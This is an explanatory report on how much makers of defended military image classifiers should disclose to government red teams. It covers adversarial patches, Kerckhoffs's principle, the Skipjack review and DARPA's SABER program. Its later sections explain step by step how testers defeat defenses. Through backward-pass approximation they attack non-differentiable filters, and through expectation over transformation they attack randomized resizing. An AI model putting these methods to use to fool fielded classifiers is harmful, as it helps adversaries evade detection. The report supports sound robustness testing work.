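# Disclosure of AI defense internals by vendors to government adversarial testers

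## Defended AI models and the people who test them

Disclosure of defense internals means that the maker of an AI model tells outside testers how the model's built-in protections against deliberate deception work. The issue comes up when a contractor sells such a model to the US Defense Department and government staff have to find out whether the protections hold before the military relies on it. A tester who does not know how a protection works may fail to break it and conclude that it is strong, when an opponent with more knowledge or time would get through. What the contractor has to reveal, and on what terms, depends partly on how models are attacked and partly on contract law and test policy.

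Most of the research concerns models that interpret images, and the military uses many of these. Maven, a Defense Department project that began in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video and alerts analysts to anything that looks unusual. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition.

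### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Suppose a drone photographs a truck parked in the open, and the picture goes to a detector, a model that finds and labels objects in images and passes the results to an analyst. If the truck's crew has laid a printed panel on the roof, a person looking at the photograph would see a truck with an odd poster on it. But the panel lowers the detector's confidence that a vehicle is there below its cut-off, so the detector doesn't report the truck to the analyst.

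Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe how to make such a panel. They paste a patch onto the roofs of cars in aerial images, run the detector, and calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the detector's confidence. They then change the colors a little in the direction that lowers confidence, and repeat. Extra terms in the formula they optimize keep the pattern smooth and the colors printable. The printed roof panel measures about 1.2 by 0.84 meters.

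In tests on digital images, the patch cut the detector's mean average precision, a score that rises when it finds vehicles and falls when it raises false alarms, from 56.22% to 5.98%. A random patch cut it to 20.01%, so covering part of the roof caused much of the drop and the pattern caused the rest. Printed panels work less reliably. In physical results that Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, a roof panel reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the vehicle, the light and whether the car was moving.

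Researchers have tried the same thing with military subjects, so far only on digital images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, a Dutch team that included a member from the defense ministry, used a patch one tenth as wide and one tenth as high as the box around the plane to hide aircraft from a detector. The detector's average precision was 37.8%, compared with 94.0% with a random patch of the same size. A garish patch on a wing might still catch a human eye, so *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a German paper given at a military conference, restricts the attack to ordinary camouflage colors in splinter-like shapes. On simulated clothing, the best of these patterns lowered a person detector's average precision to 0.26, compared with 0.70 for unoptimized patterns in the same colors.

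A classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, has the same weakness as a detector. For an image x with the correct label y, researchers usually define an adversarial example as any image x′ that the model labels as something other than y and that satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how far apart two images are and ε is a limit. For a panel, the natural limit is on its size and position, since the pattern within its borders can be anything.

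Ordinary testing tends to miss such inputs. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). An attacker, however, searches for the failure rather than sampling at random. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

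### The main kinds of defense

A defense is any part of a system meant to keep adversarial examples from working. Four kinds are relevant to this report, and a product can combine them.

Input preprocessing alters the image before it reaches the model. A denoising filter, for instance, smooths away fine detail, which may also remove the attacker's pattern. This takes little compute, and the model may not need retraining.

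Randomization makes an unpredictable change to each input, such as resizing an image by a random amount, so that an attacker cannot know exactly what the model will receive. One version, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the model's most common answer. Unlike random resizing alone, it comes with a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size will not alter the answer, though only for some of the images in a test set.

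Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. According to a taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model. The method requires a lot of computing and usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

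Detection here means looking for the attack rather than the vehicle. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), researchers made 24 patches that weakened an overhead-image detector, then trained a second model on ten of them to detect patches. The approach is appealing because a conspicuous patch is itself a clue. But an attacker can also target the second model, and NIST cites work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

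NIST counts adversarial training and randomized smoothing, but not filters or detection, among the few approaches that have held up against strong attacks. A buyer would therefore want to know which parts of a product protect the model. That information is in the defense internals, which are the preprocessing, randomization, training method, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), thresholds and code that make up the defense.

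### Terms used in testing

*White-box access* is full knowledge of the system, including its defenses. A tester who has it can compute gradients directly, as Woo and Lee did. NIST studies white-box attacks mainly because they test a system against a worst-case opponent.

An attacker with *black-box access*, who can only send inputs and see outputs, can still succeed. NIST reports that recent methods can fool classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also design a pattern on a substitute model and then use it against the target. The camouflage patterns in the German paper, designed against one detector of the YOLO family, lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37 across four generations of that family. This result does not establish how well the patterns would work against less closely related models.

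*Gray-box access* covers everything in between. A tester might know the model's architecture but not its weights, or know that a filter exists but not its settings. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, is forming a red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses) for military AI through its SABER program. DARPA plans to supply different amounts of system information and examine the effect, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

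*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on how much the attack can change each input. If testers attack 1,000 images and the model labels 620 of them correctly, robust accuracy is 62%. Testers usually can't compute the worst case, so they approximate it with the best attack they have. A better attack on the same images may lower the figure, so the measured value is best read as an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

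An attacker designs an *adaptive attack* against a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without such attacks "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were developed against older defenses and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons. They assume that the attacker knows the defense's design, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs's principle.

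*Gradient masking* occurs when a defense hides the signal that standard attacks follow but doesn't remove the inputs that fool the model. As Carlini and colleagues explain, an attacker who knows about the masking can recover a usable signal, for instance by querying the model or minimizing a different quantity. A tester who doesn't know about it records a high robust accuracy even though the model can still be fooled.

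### Who takes part in a defense purchase

The *program office* is the government team that runs the purchase. It turns a military need into requirements, manages the contract and is responsible for cost and schedule. It also has the most influence over what testers will receive, because the contract sets much of the government's technical data rights, which are its license to use, copy and share a contractor's technical information.

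The *contractor* signs that contract and delivers the system, often with parts from *subcontractors*. One firm may supply the base model, another the training images, and a third the filter. The government normally has no contract with the subcontractors, and the contractor may not have all the internals a tester would ask for.

*Developmental testers* work while the design can still change. The Defense Department office that oversees this kind of testing published a guidebook for them. In it, the office urges programs to bring in test teams early, because developers keep refining a machine-learning model and each refinement needs evaluation.

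The *operational test agencies* test a system later. They belong to the military services but are separate from the program office, and they test under realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use the system. Their findings can inform an acceptance test, which decides whether the government takes delivery of a system or fields it.

Above them stands the *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, or DOT&E. Congress created the office in 1983 to advise the defense secretary, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* recounts. The Director is a presidential appointee whom the Senate confirms, and oversees operational testing across the department. Amy Henninger has held the post since March 23, 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D.*

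After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025, the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered only to 45 by January 2026, according to the unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The list of programs under its oversight shrank from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. An AI model in a modest program may well get no attention from the Director, and handing over a defense's code helps only if somebody on the government side has the time and skill to attack it. Outsiders also have less information. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had taken all its public reports off its website and that members of Congress had then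 demanded an explanation.

Outside laboratories fill some of the gap. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs a federally funded research center that analyzes tests for the Director and manages a repository of test data. For work on attacks against AI, the government has drawn on companies, nonprofits and universities. DARPA's *GARD* describes an earlier program in which researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built shared tools for attacking models and evaluating defenses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the ability to assess fielded military AI for vulnerability to such attacks remains limited.

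Some of these helpers also sell to the military. BAE Systems, a large defense company, won a $3.9 million contract under SABER to help find weaknesses in AI-enabled ground and air vehicles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. A smaller firm with a clever filter could reasonably ask who will read its code, though nothing suggests that BAE has misused anything it learned.

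### An invented purchase

In a hypothetical case, a contractor offers the Army a classifier that labels vehicles in drone images. The system runs each image through a denoising filter, resizes it by a random amount, and passes it to an adversarially trained model. The contractor calls all three measures proprietary and proposes that the government test the product as a sealed unit, supplying images and receiving only labels.

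Army testers try a set of well-known attacks, and most of the attacks fail. The training may have made the model hard to fool, or the filter and the resizing may have only disrupted these particular attacks. In the second case, a panel designed to account for both steps would make the model label a tank as a truck. The testers cannot readily tell from the model's labels alone which explanation is correct.

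The testers want the internals so they can design attacks against the defense the contractor actually built. The contractor fears that a competitor will get hold of a trade secret once those internals leave the company.

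## Kerckhoffs's principle and what an enemy would know

Testing the classifier as a sealed unit would be fair if wartime enemies knew as little about the filter and the resizing as the Army's testers do. Cryptographers in the nineteenth century also faced the question of how much an enemy would know about their ciphers, and the field came to work by the rule that the enemy should be assumed to know how the system works.

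### From ciphers to image classifiers

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), published in a French military journal. He distinguished a cipher that a few people use for a while from one that an army's commanders will use indefinitely, and set six requirements for the army's cipher. Two of these are that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, and that its users must be able to change the key at will.

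Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines that officers used to encipher messages, as distinct from the key. Even without treachery, if too many people hold secret equipment, the enemy may capture it in any engagement that one of them fights in. Kerckhoffs complained that in practice the need for secrecy restricted ciphers to commanders in chief.

Some experts at the time thought this was too strict. They argued that battlefield orders matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if users can change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that an enemy who has worked out one message can instantly read every later message in the same key. He also thought it was a mistake to rely on users changing keys on time during a long campaign. Both replies apply to image classifiers, since a pattern that fools one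 copy of a model will probably fool every identical copy until somebody replaces the model.

*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws a broader rule from the 1883 requirements: any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Petitcolas also quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system."

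Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers under the name "open design". In a passage quoted in Shostack's *Friday Star Wars*, they say that a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and not on attackers' ignorance. They reason that if the protection is all in the keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a skeptical user can check that it is good enough. A contractor may have sound commercial reasons to hide a filter from government testers, but one who objects that showing it to them would make it less effective is admitting that it works partly because attackers don't know about it.

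Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning in 2019. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

### What a defender can reasonably keep secret

The principle still allows some secrets, such as keys in cryptography. Carlini and colleagues ask a defender to justify each one. They say a legitimate secret should generally be easy to replace after a leak, using an efficient procedure, and that an attacker who queries the system should not be able to extract any information about it.

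A fresh random seed meets both conditions. If the classifier picks a new random size for each image, an attacker can't use past sizes to predict later ones. The attacker may still know the distribution, for example that the system resizes each image to between 80% and 120% of its original dimensions, so a tester needs to know it too. But if a contractor compiled one seed into every unit, that seed would be a fixed secret, and the enemy could read it from any unit.

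Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to the model's output every time. Replacing it would be easy, but hiding it is not. Suppose that an attacker expects the model to give an image scores of 2.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "tank", and the system returns 2.3 and 0.1. Subtracting one pair from the other gives 0.3 and −0.4, which is the secret. (The attacker needs to see scores for this. A system that returns only labels gives away less with each query.)

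They don't discuss filters or weights, but the conditions are easy enough to apply. The design of a denoising filter fails the replacement condition, because after a leak the contractor would have to invent another filter, possibly retrain the model on images that have passed through it, test the result and install it on every unit. The design may also leak through queries, because a patient attacker can send images with finer and finer detail and see which differences stop affecting the output. The filter's strength setting is easier to change than its design, though the same probing might reveal it.

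Model weights are harder to classify as part of the system or as the key. They are a little like a key because they are a long string of numbers that the developer can replace by retraining from a different random start. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, recommend testing against an attacker who knows the architecture, the defense, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the weights. They consider this consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, although they call resistance to a white-box attacker the ultimate objective.

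Leaked weights are harder to replace than a leaked key. An army can change its key and make the old one useless against new messages, but adversarial examples made for one version of a model often work on a version retrained by the same method. Ge and colleagues' attacker exploits this. Retraining is also slower and more expensive than drawing a new key. So weights may be worth guarding, but a buyer shouldn't accept a claim of robustness that holds only while they remain secret.

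### Showing experts a secret without publishing it

Petitcolas points out that Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to treat a method as public while they create it, but doesn't require them to publish it. A contractor can therefore let a few testers study a filter closely and keep it from everyone else.

In 1993, the US government offered outside experts access to Skipjack, a classified cipher. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it for the Clipper program, which was to encrypt communications while letting law enforcement recover the keys with legal authorization. Critics suspected a hidden trap door. According to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993), NIST invited 11 experts to examine the cipher if they would obtain a security clearance and report their findings publicly without revealing how it worked, but six declined.

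The five who accepted described their work in the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They met for three days in June at a research center of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Skipjack's designer gave them a complete description of the algorithm, the reason for each feature and the history of the design, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how the agency had tried to break it. The reviewers then worked separately for some weeks. Denning ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer. She also checked whether differential cryptanalysis, which exploits how differences between messages pass through a cipher, would recover a key faster than trying every possible key. Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers that the NSA used for classified data.

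The reviewers found no significant risk of a shortcut attack on Skipjack, and they calculated how long trying every key would remain impractical. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so an attacker would have 2²⁴ times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to that of breaking DES in 1993. The reviewers assumed throughout that the attacker knew the algorithm, and they concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on its secrecy.

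The government still had reasons to keep the Clipper algorithm classified, and the reviewers accepted them. Anyone with the algorithm could build devices that worked with Clipper equipment but left out the law enforcement access. Publication would also have exposed design techniques that the NSA used elsewhere. Similarly, a contractor's good reasons for keeping a proprietary filter's method from the public may not apply to the people testing it.

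The review had weaknesses as a model for testing. Brickell and colleagues said an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many person-years, so they concentrated on reviewing the agency's own design and evaluation process and ran a few tests themselves. One reviewer, Maher of AT&T, was working on a telephone security device that used the chip. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption product, told Gomes that the review would cover only part of Clipper, leaving plenty of other places to intercept messages. The panel planned to address the wider system in a later report.

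The government published Skipjack on June 24, 1998. About a week later, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) broke a variant that lacked three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps for combining bits. The attack needed 512 chosen messages and about a million steps. It did not break Skipjack itself, so it doesn't contradict the panel. But it does suggest that a larger group of unpaid and possibly hostile analysts will find things that five invited experts do not, and a program office that chooses confidential disclosure gives up those findings.

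### Why an uninformed tester's failure is weak evidence

Skipjack's reviewers had the algorithm, so they could test a definite claim. A contractor who sells a robust classifier also makes a claim, and the logical form of that claim explains why testers need so much information.

The contractor claims that no permitted attack works: for every image x in some set, and every altered image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, the model still gives the right label. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal. The claim needs a stated limit, or nobody can disprove it. If the contractor promises resistance to panels of up to one square meter and a tester succeeds with a three-square-meter panel, the Army has learned something useful, but the result doesn't disprove the contractor's claim.

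One successful attack within the limit refutes the claim, however little the tester knew. If a sealed unit fails against well-known attacks, the Army can reject it without seeing any code. Disclosure matters when the attacks fail, because a failed attack is evidence for the defense only to the extent that the tester would have found a weakness if one existed.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the defense is as strong as the contractor says, and let d be the probability that the tester would break it if it were not. After the tester fails, the probability that the defense is strong becomes

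p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose p is 50%. If the tester would break only one weak defense in ten, a failed attack raises the probability to about 53%. If the tester would break nine in ten, it rises to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two reports of no successful attack could deserve very different levels of trust.

A tester who knows nothing about a new defense probably has a low d, since well-known attacks suit older defenses. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner tested some defenses against attackers who didn't know a defense was there, to show that it failed even then. Other researchers later cited the paper to justify testing only against such attackers. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner regret not having ruled out this use of their paper, and they call resistance to an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". For example,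 Ge and colleagues note that MagNet, a defense that detects and cleans suspicious images, was evaluated by its developers only on adversarial examples made without knowledge of it, and that an attack designed to evade its detectors was later effective.

If the Army's testers know less than the enemy will, their d is a poor guide to the enemy's chances. If they know at least as much, their failure to break the defense is some evidence of what the enemy can do. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. This is true of the defense itself, but a particular white-box test can still miss a weakness that a black-box attack finds if the tester chooses a poor method.

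### DARPA's objection

The argument depends on what the enemy will actually know, and DARPA has questioned whether research on white-box attacks is a good guide to that. In its 2025 solicitation for a red-team program, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the agency observed that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in controlled settings, with perfect control over the inputs and unrestricted access to the model. It warned that such results "may mislead" about how well the attacks would work in military operations. In DARPA's view, the results give a large upper bound on the damage, and nobody knows whether real attacks would come near it.

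An enemy who wants to fool a drone's classifier has to get the weights, a step researchers usually skip, and then get a pattern in front of the camera. The angle of view, light, weather and glare all affect a patch in a field, and the camera and the target may both be moving. The printed roof panels that Woo and Lee discuss had this trouble even on cars. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), a news release about the program, contains the same warning about laboratory results.

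A contractor could argue that white-box testing is unfair because it might lead the Army to reject a classifier that no real enemy could fool, leaving soldiers without a useful tool.

SABER's design follows from this criticism. Companies develop attack tools, and other DARPA and government research teams supply AI systems they have already built. A government team then attacks those systems in two exercises. In one, the attackers try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other they try to make drones fail their missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each. The first is a baseline in which the attackers use only existing tools.

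DARPA told bidders that attackers would not get passwords, backdoors in the sensors or model weights before an attack. But the rules allowed them to steal the weights by cyber means if they then used them to improve an attack on the AI. So the exercises treat knowledge of the model as something an attacker can obtain with effort.

The program's measure of success includes that price. DARPA scores the attackers' effectiveness as

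1 / (aP + bT + cC),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from zero to one, and a, b and c are weights that reflect the setting. Suppose that an attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 60% of normal, T and C are both 0.4, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The score is 1/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2. If the attackers first had to spend time extracting the model, so that T rose to 0.8, the same damage would score only about 1.7. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the end of each exercise.

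This score measures the red team more than the system it attacks. In the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the program's manager, Bastian (2025), offers the score's reciprocal as a proxy for operational security risk. But the reciprocal gets smaller as attacks get better, so a low value would have to mean a high risk.

DARPA says in its FAQ that it will experiment with white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. It doesn't define "hidden-box", but it was answering a question about whether scenarios would range from white-box to "no box", which suggests an attacker who cannot even query the system. It also doesn't explain how a white-box trial fits with the rule against handing out weights before an attack. Some trials may be exceptions, or the attackers may have to extract the weights first. Either way, by comparing levels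 of access on the same systems, DARPA could find out how much safer a system is in the field when an enemy knows less about it.

DARPA had told bidders to expect work to start in November 2025, but it awarded BAE Systems' contract on February 1, 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin on the same date. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the ground vehicle exercise started around June 2026 and the drone exercise will end around November 2027.

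No results from the exercises appear to be public as of early December 2026, and they may remain unpublished because participants need Secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The suggestion that white-box research overstates the danger is a reasonable hypothesis, but no published field test supports it so far. DARPA itself describes the operational risks as largely unknown.

The danger could also be greater than white-box research suggests. In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian told SIGNAL Media that people had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. For example, a filter that resists every printed panel would not stop someone who has tampered with the training data.

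### How an enemy could learn the defense

DARPA's objection is strongest if the enemy will stay ignorant for as long as the system is in service. That could change in several ways, some more plausible than others.

Kerckhoffs worried about capture. If the classifier runs on the drone, the drone carries the filter and the weights, and some drones will come down in enemy territory. DARPA told SABER bidders to assume that a drone carries a small model. If the drone only sends pictures to a classifier on a server in the rear, a crashed drone reveals much less. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips can slow down an enemy who has the hardware. The NSA planned to put Skipjack in tamper-resistant devices, but the cipher's reviewers still analyzed it as though the attacker knew the algorithm.

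An enemy who copies the software still has to understand it, and AI agents can make that easier. Hobbyists already rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a process called decompilation. The work suits AI agents because software can automatically check the rebuilt version against the original. An enemy could check a rebuilt denoising filter in the same way, by running the same images through it and the captured filter and comparing the results. However, the hobbyists started with a program they could read, while a military device might be encrypted. Weights don't need rebuilding, because they are data that an enemy can use if they can read them. The training method isn't stored on the drone.

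An enemy could also steal the code away from the battlefield, since the contractor and its subcontractors may hold copies on ordinary company networks. DARPA considers cyber theft realistic enough to include in its exercises. Armies have lost secrets to theft before. Kerckhoffs recounts that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

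The risk from insiders is harder to estimate for any given product. Engineers who know how the filter works change employers, and some might talk or sell what they know. The likelihood of this grows with the number of people who know the secret and the number of years it must be kept, and including a few government testers doesn't change either much.

*Model extraction* means copying a model by sending it many inputs and learning from the outputs. DARPA counts model stealing among the attacks that research has confirmed in theory, mostly in controlled conditions. For the Army's classifier, the possibility of extraction is a weak reply on its own, because the labels go to an American analyst and the enemy never sees them. The reply is stronger if the enemy captures a working unit, which it can query as often as it likes, or if the contractor sells a similar product commercially.

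The enemy may not need the model itself. Ge and colleagues studied attackers who train their own substitute models and design adversarial examples on those. Such attackers usually train one substitute and hope that the examples also fool the target. Ge and colleagues' attacker trains many, looks for alterations that fool several of them at once, and tests the results on further substitutes kept aside. The attacker then tries only the examples that fool enough of these on the target. This raised the success rate significantly, so a test with a single substitute can make a defense look better than it is.

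The method requires knowledge of the defense and the training process. Ge and colleagues consider this realistic, especially in academic work, where published papers describe both. A military contractor publishes much less, so the enemy would have to guess the design or learn it another way. For the Army's classifier, the most worrying leak may therefore be a description of the filter and the training rather than the weights. A former employee could give that description from memory.

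These routes make it a poor assumption that the enemy will stay ignorant of how a system works if it runs on hardware the enemy can capture. The assumption is somewhat better for a system that stays on a guarded server. The routes don't answer DARPA's point about glare and viewing angles, because stealing a filter doesn't make a printed panel any easier to see. But testers can assume an informed enemy without assuming perfect control of the image. They can study the filter's code, design a panel to defeat it, print the panel and fly the drone over it on a cloudy afternoon.

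### What each kind of test measures

A white-box test estimates the classifier's worst-case failure against an attacker who knows everything about it but stays within the stated limit. The estimate doesn't become outdated when the enemy captures a drone. But a commander can't use it to judge how likely an attack is, what resources it would require, or whether the enemy could carry it out this year.

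A restricted-access field test measures operational risk, meaning the damage that an enemy with a given amount of knowledge, time and money could do now. This is closer to what a commander wants to know before a mission. But the result holds only for the enemy the testers imagined, and one leaked document can make it obsolete without anyone on the American side noticing.

For the Army's classifier, it would make sense to run both tests under the same outdoor conditions. Suppose the model labels 85% of attacked images correctly when testers have only the sealed unit, and 40% when they also have the internals. The difference of 45 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much of the protection depends on the enemy not knowing the internals. The program office could then ask how long the internals are likely to stay secret, and how quickly the contractor could replace the filter once they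 were known. If the model scored 80% in both tests, secrecy would matter much less to the decision.

Bastian has proposed something similar for military AI in general. The Defense Department already tests cybersecurity in cooperative phases and then in adversarial ones, and Bastian's slides apply the same sequence to attacks on AI. A contractor who agrees only to the sealed-unit test is agreeing to the adversarial phase without the cooperative one.

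## What each disclosed part lets a tester do

A cooperative test of the Army's classifier would start with a request for its internals: the denoising filter, the rules for random resizing, and the weights and training records of the model behind them. Each item helps with a different part of building an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into four steps, which it describes as mirroring what a human attacker does. The tester gets the defended model to run on an image, finds a way to compute gradients through the whole system, takes one step along the gradient to check that the direction is useful, and then repeats the step many times. Computing the gradients is often the hardest part, because many defenses interfere with them.

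### Preprocessing filters

The repeated step usually has this form:

x_new = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

L, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss for every pixel, α sets the step size, and Proj moves the image back within the permitted limit if the step exceeds it. To find these slopes, software works backward from the output and multiplies the slopes of all the stages. If one stage has a slope of zero, the product is zero and the image doesn't change.

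Many filters contain a non-differentiable stage, meaning one with no usable slope. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat parts.

Suppose a toy system takes a single number as input. A filter rounds it to the nearest whole number, and an alarm sounds if the result is 3 or more. An input of 2.4 rounds to 2, so the alarm does not sound. A tester wants to cause a false alarm but may change the input by at most 0.2. The slope of the rounding function is zero at 2.4, since nearby inputs such as 2.41 and 2.45 also round to 2. A standard attack therefore computes a gradient of zero, stays at 2.4 and fails, even though 2.6 is within the limit and would set off the alarm by rounding to 3.

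Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this problem called *backward pass differentiable approximation*. The tester runs the real filter when computing the system's output (the forward pass) but replaces it with something smooth when working backward to find the slopes (the backward pass). A denoising filter should return an image much like the one it received, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. For a filter g and a model f,

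∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

In the toy system, the forward pass gives 2. If the alarm's score is the rounded number, its slope is 1. The backward pass multiplies this by the identity's slope of 1, and the positive result means the tester should increase the input. Increasing it by 0.2 gives 2.6, which sets off the alarm when it goes through the real filter.

The tester needs the real filter for the forward pass. A tester with the alarm but not the filter would calculate that 2.6 is less than 3 and conclude that no permitted change works. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in real defenses. When they used the replacement for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times less effective.

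If the input were a single number, anybody could find the attack by trying 2.6. But a color image of 299 by 299 pixels contains about 268,000 numbers, and a tester without the slopes needs many more attempts to find a combination that works.

The identity function doesn't suit every filter. Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They had to write a smooth version of the encoding, which required knowing exactly how it worked. Another defense, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the quilting process.

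Filters built on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it, are harder to attack properly. Computing exact slopes through such a filter takes a lot of time and memory, so attackers often treat the filter as if it returned the image unchanged, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025). But Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that these filters move an attacked image further from the clean original. In one test on small images, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. A failed attack that assumed the image was unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the defense works. Testers would want the code and enough computing power to calculate exact slopes. *DRIFT* (2025), which compares several defenses, leaves the results for one diffusion filter blank because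 the researchers' hardware didn't have enough memory.

A tester with the right code can still run too weak an attack. *DIGN* (2026) reports about 76% robust accuracy for its own noise-and-filter defense against a 20-step gradient attack. The researchers built the attack with the noise switched off, using the real filter on the forward pass and the identity function on the backward pass, then measured accuracy on the complete random system. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps in their attacks and note that approximate gradients often require more steps. An attack using up to 5,000 score queries per image gave almost the same figure as the 20-step attack, which is some reassurance, but independent testers who had the filter could run the gradient attack for longer.

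Some developers choose rounding because it hinders attackers. *MOAT* (2026) describes a defense against inputs that slow a model down. It combines JPEG rounding with random changes, and its stated aim is to make adaptive attacks harder and require more resources. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, saying that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. DARPA's score for its red team does count the attacker's time, but a few extra seconds or hours would hardly matter to an enemy with months to design a panel.

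### Randomization

The Army's classifier also resizes each image by a random amount, so a panel that fools it at one size may fail at the next. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a technique called *expectation over transformation* for a similar problem with physical objects, which look different in every photograph. The attacker maximizes the average loss over all the transformations that the image might go through:

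maximize E_{t∼T}[L(f(t(x′)), y)], subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here t is one transformation, such as enlarging the image by 7%, T is the distribution from which the system draws it, and E stands for the average. The tester usually can't compute this average exactly, so at each step they draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each and follow the mean. The 2017 researchers used this method to design a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it 100 times. For an outdoor test, the Army could include camera angles and lighting in the same average as the resizing.

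The tester has to choose T, and the result holds only for that choice. If the Army's testers guessed 95% to 105% when the real range was 80% to 120%, their panel might fail at 115%, and they would credit the defense for a failure caused by their own guess. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack that avoids this mistake. The defense makes random shifts up to a set maximum, and at each step the attack averages over ten shifts with the same maximum.

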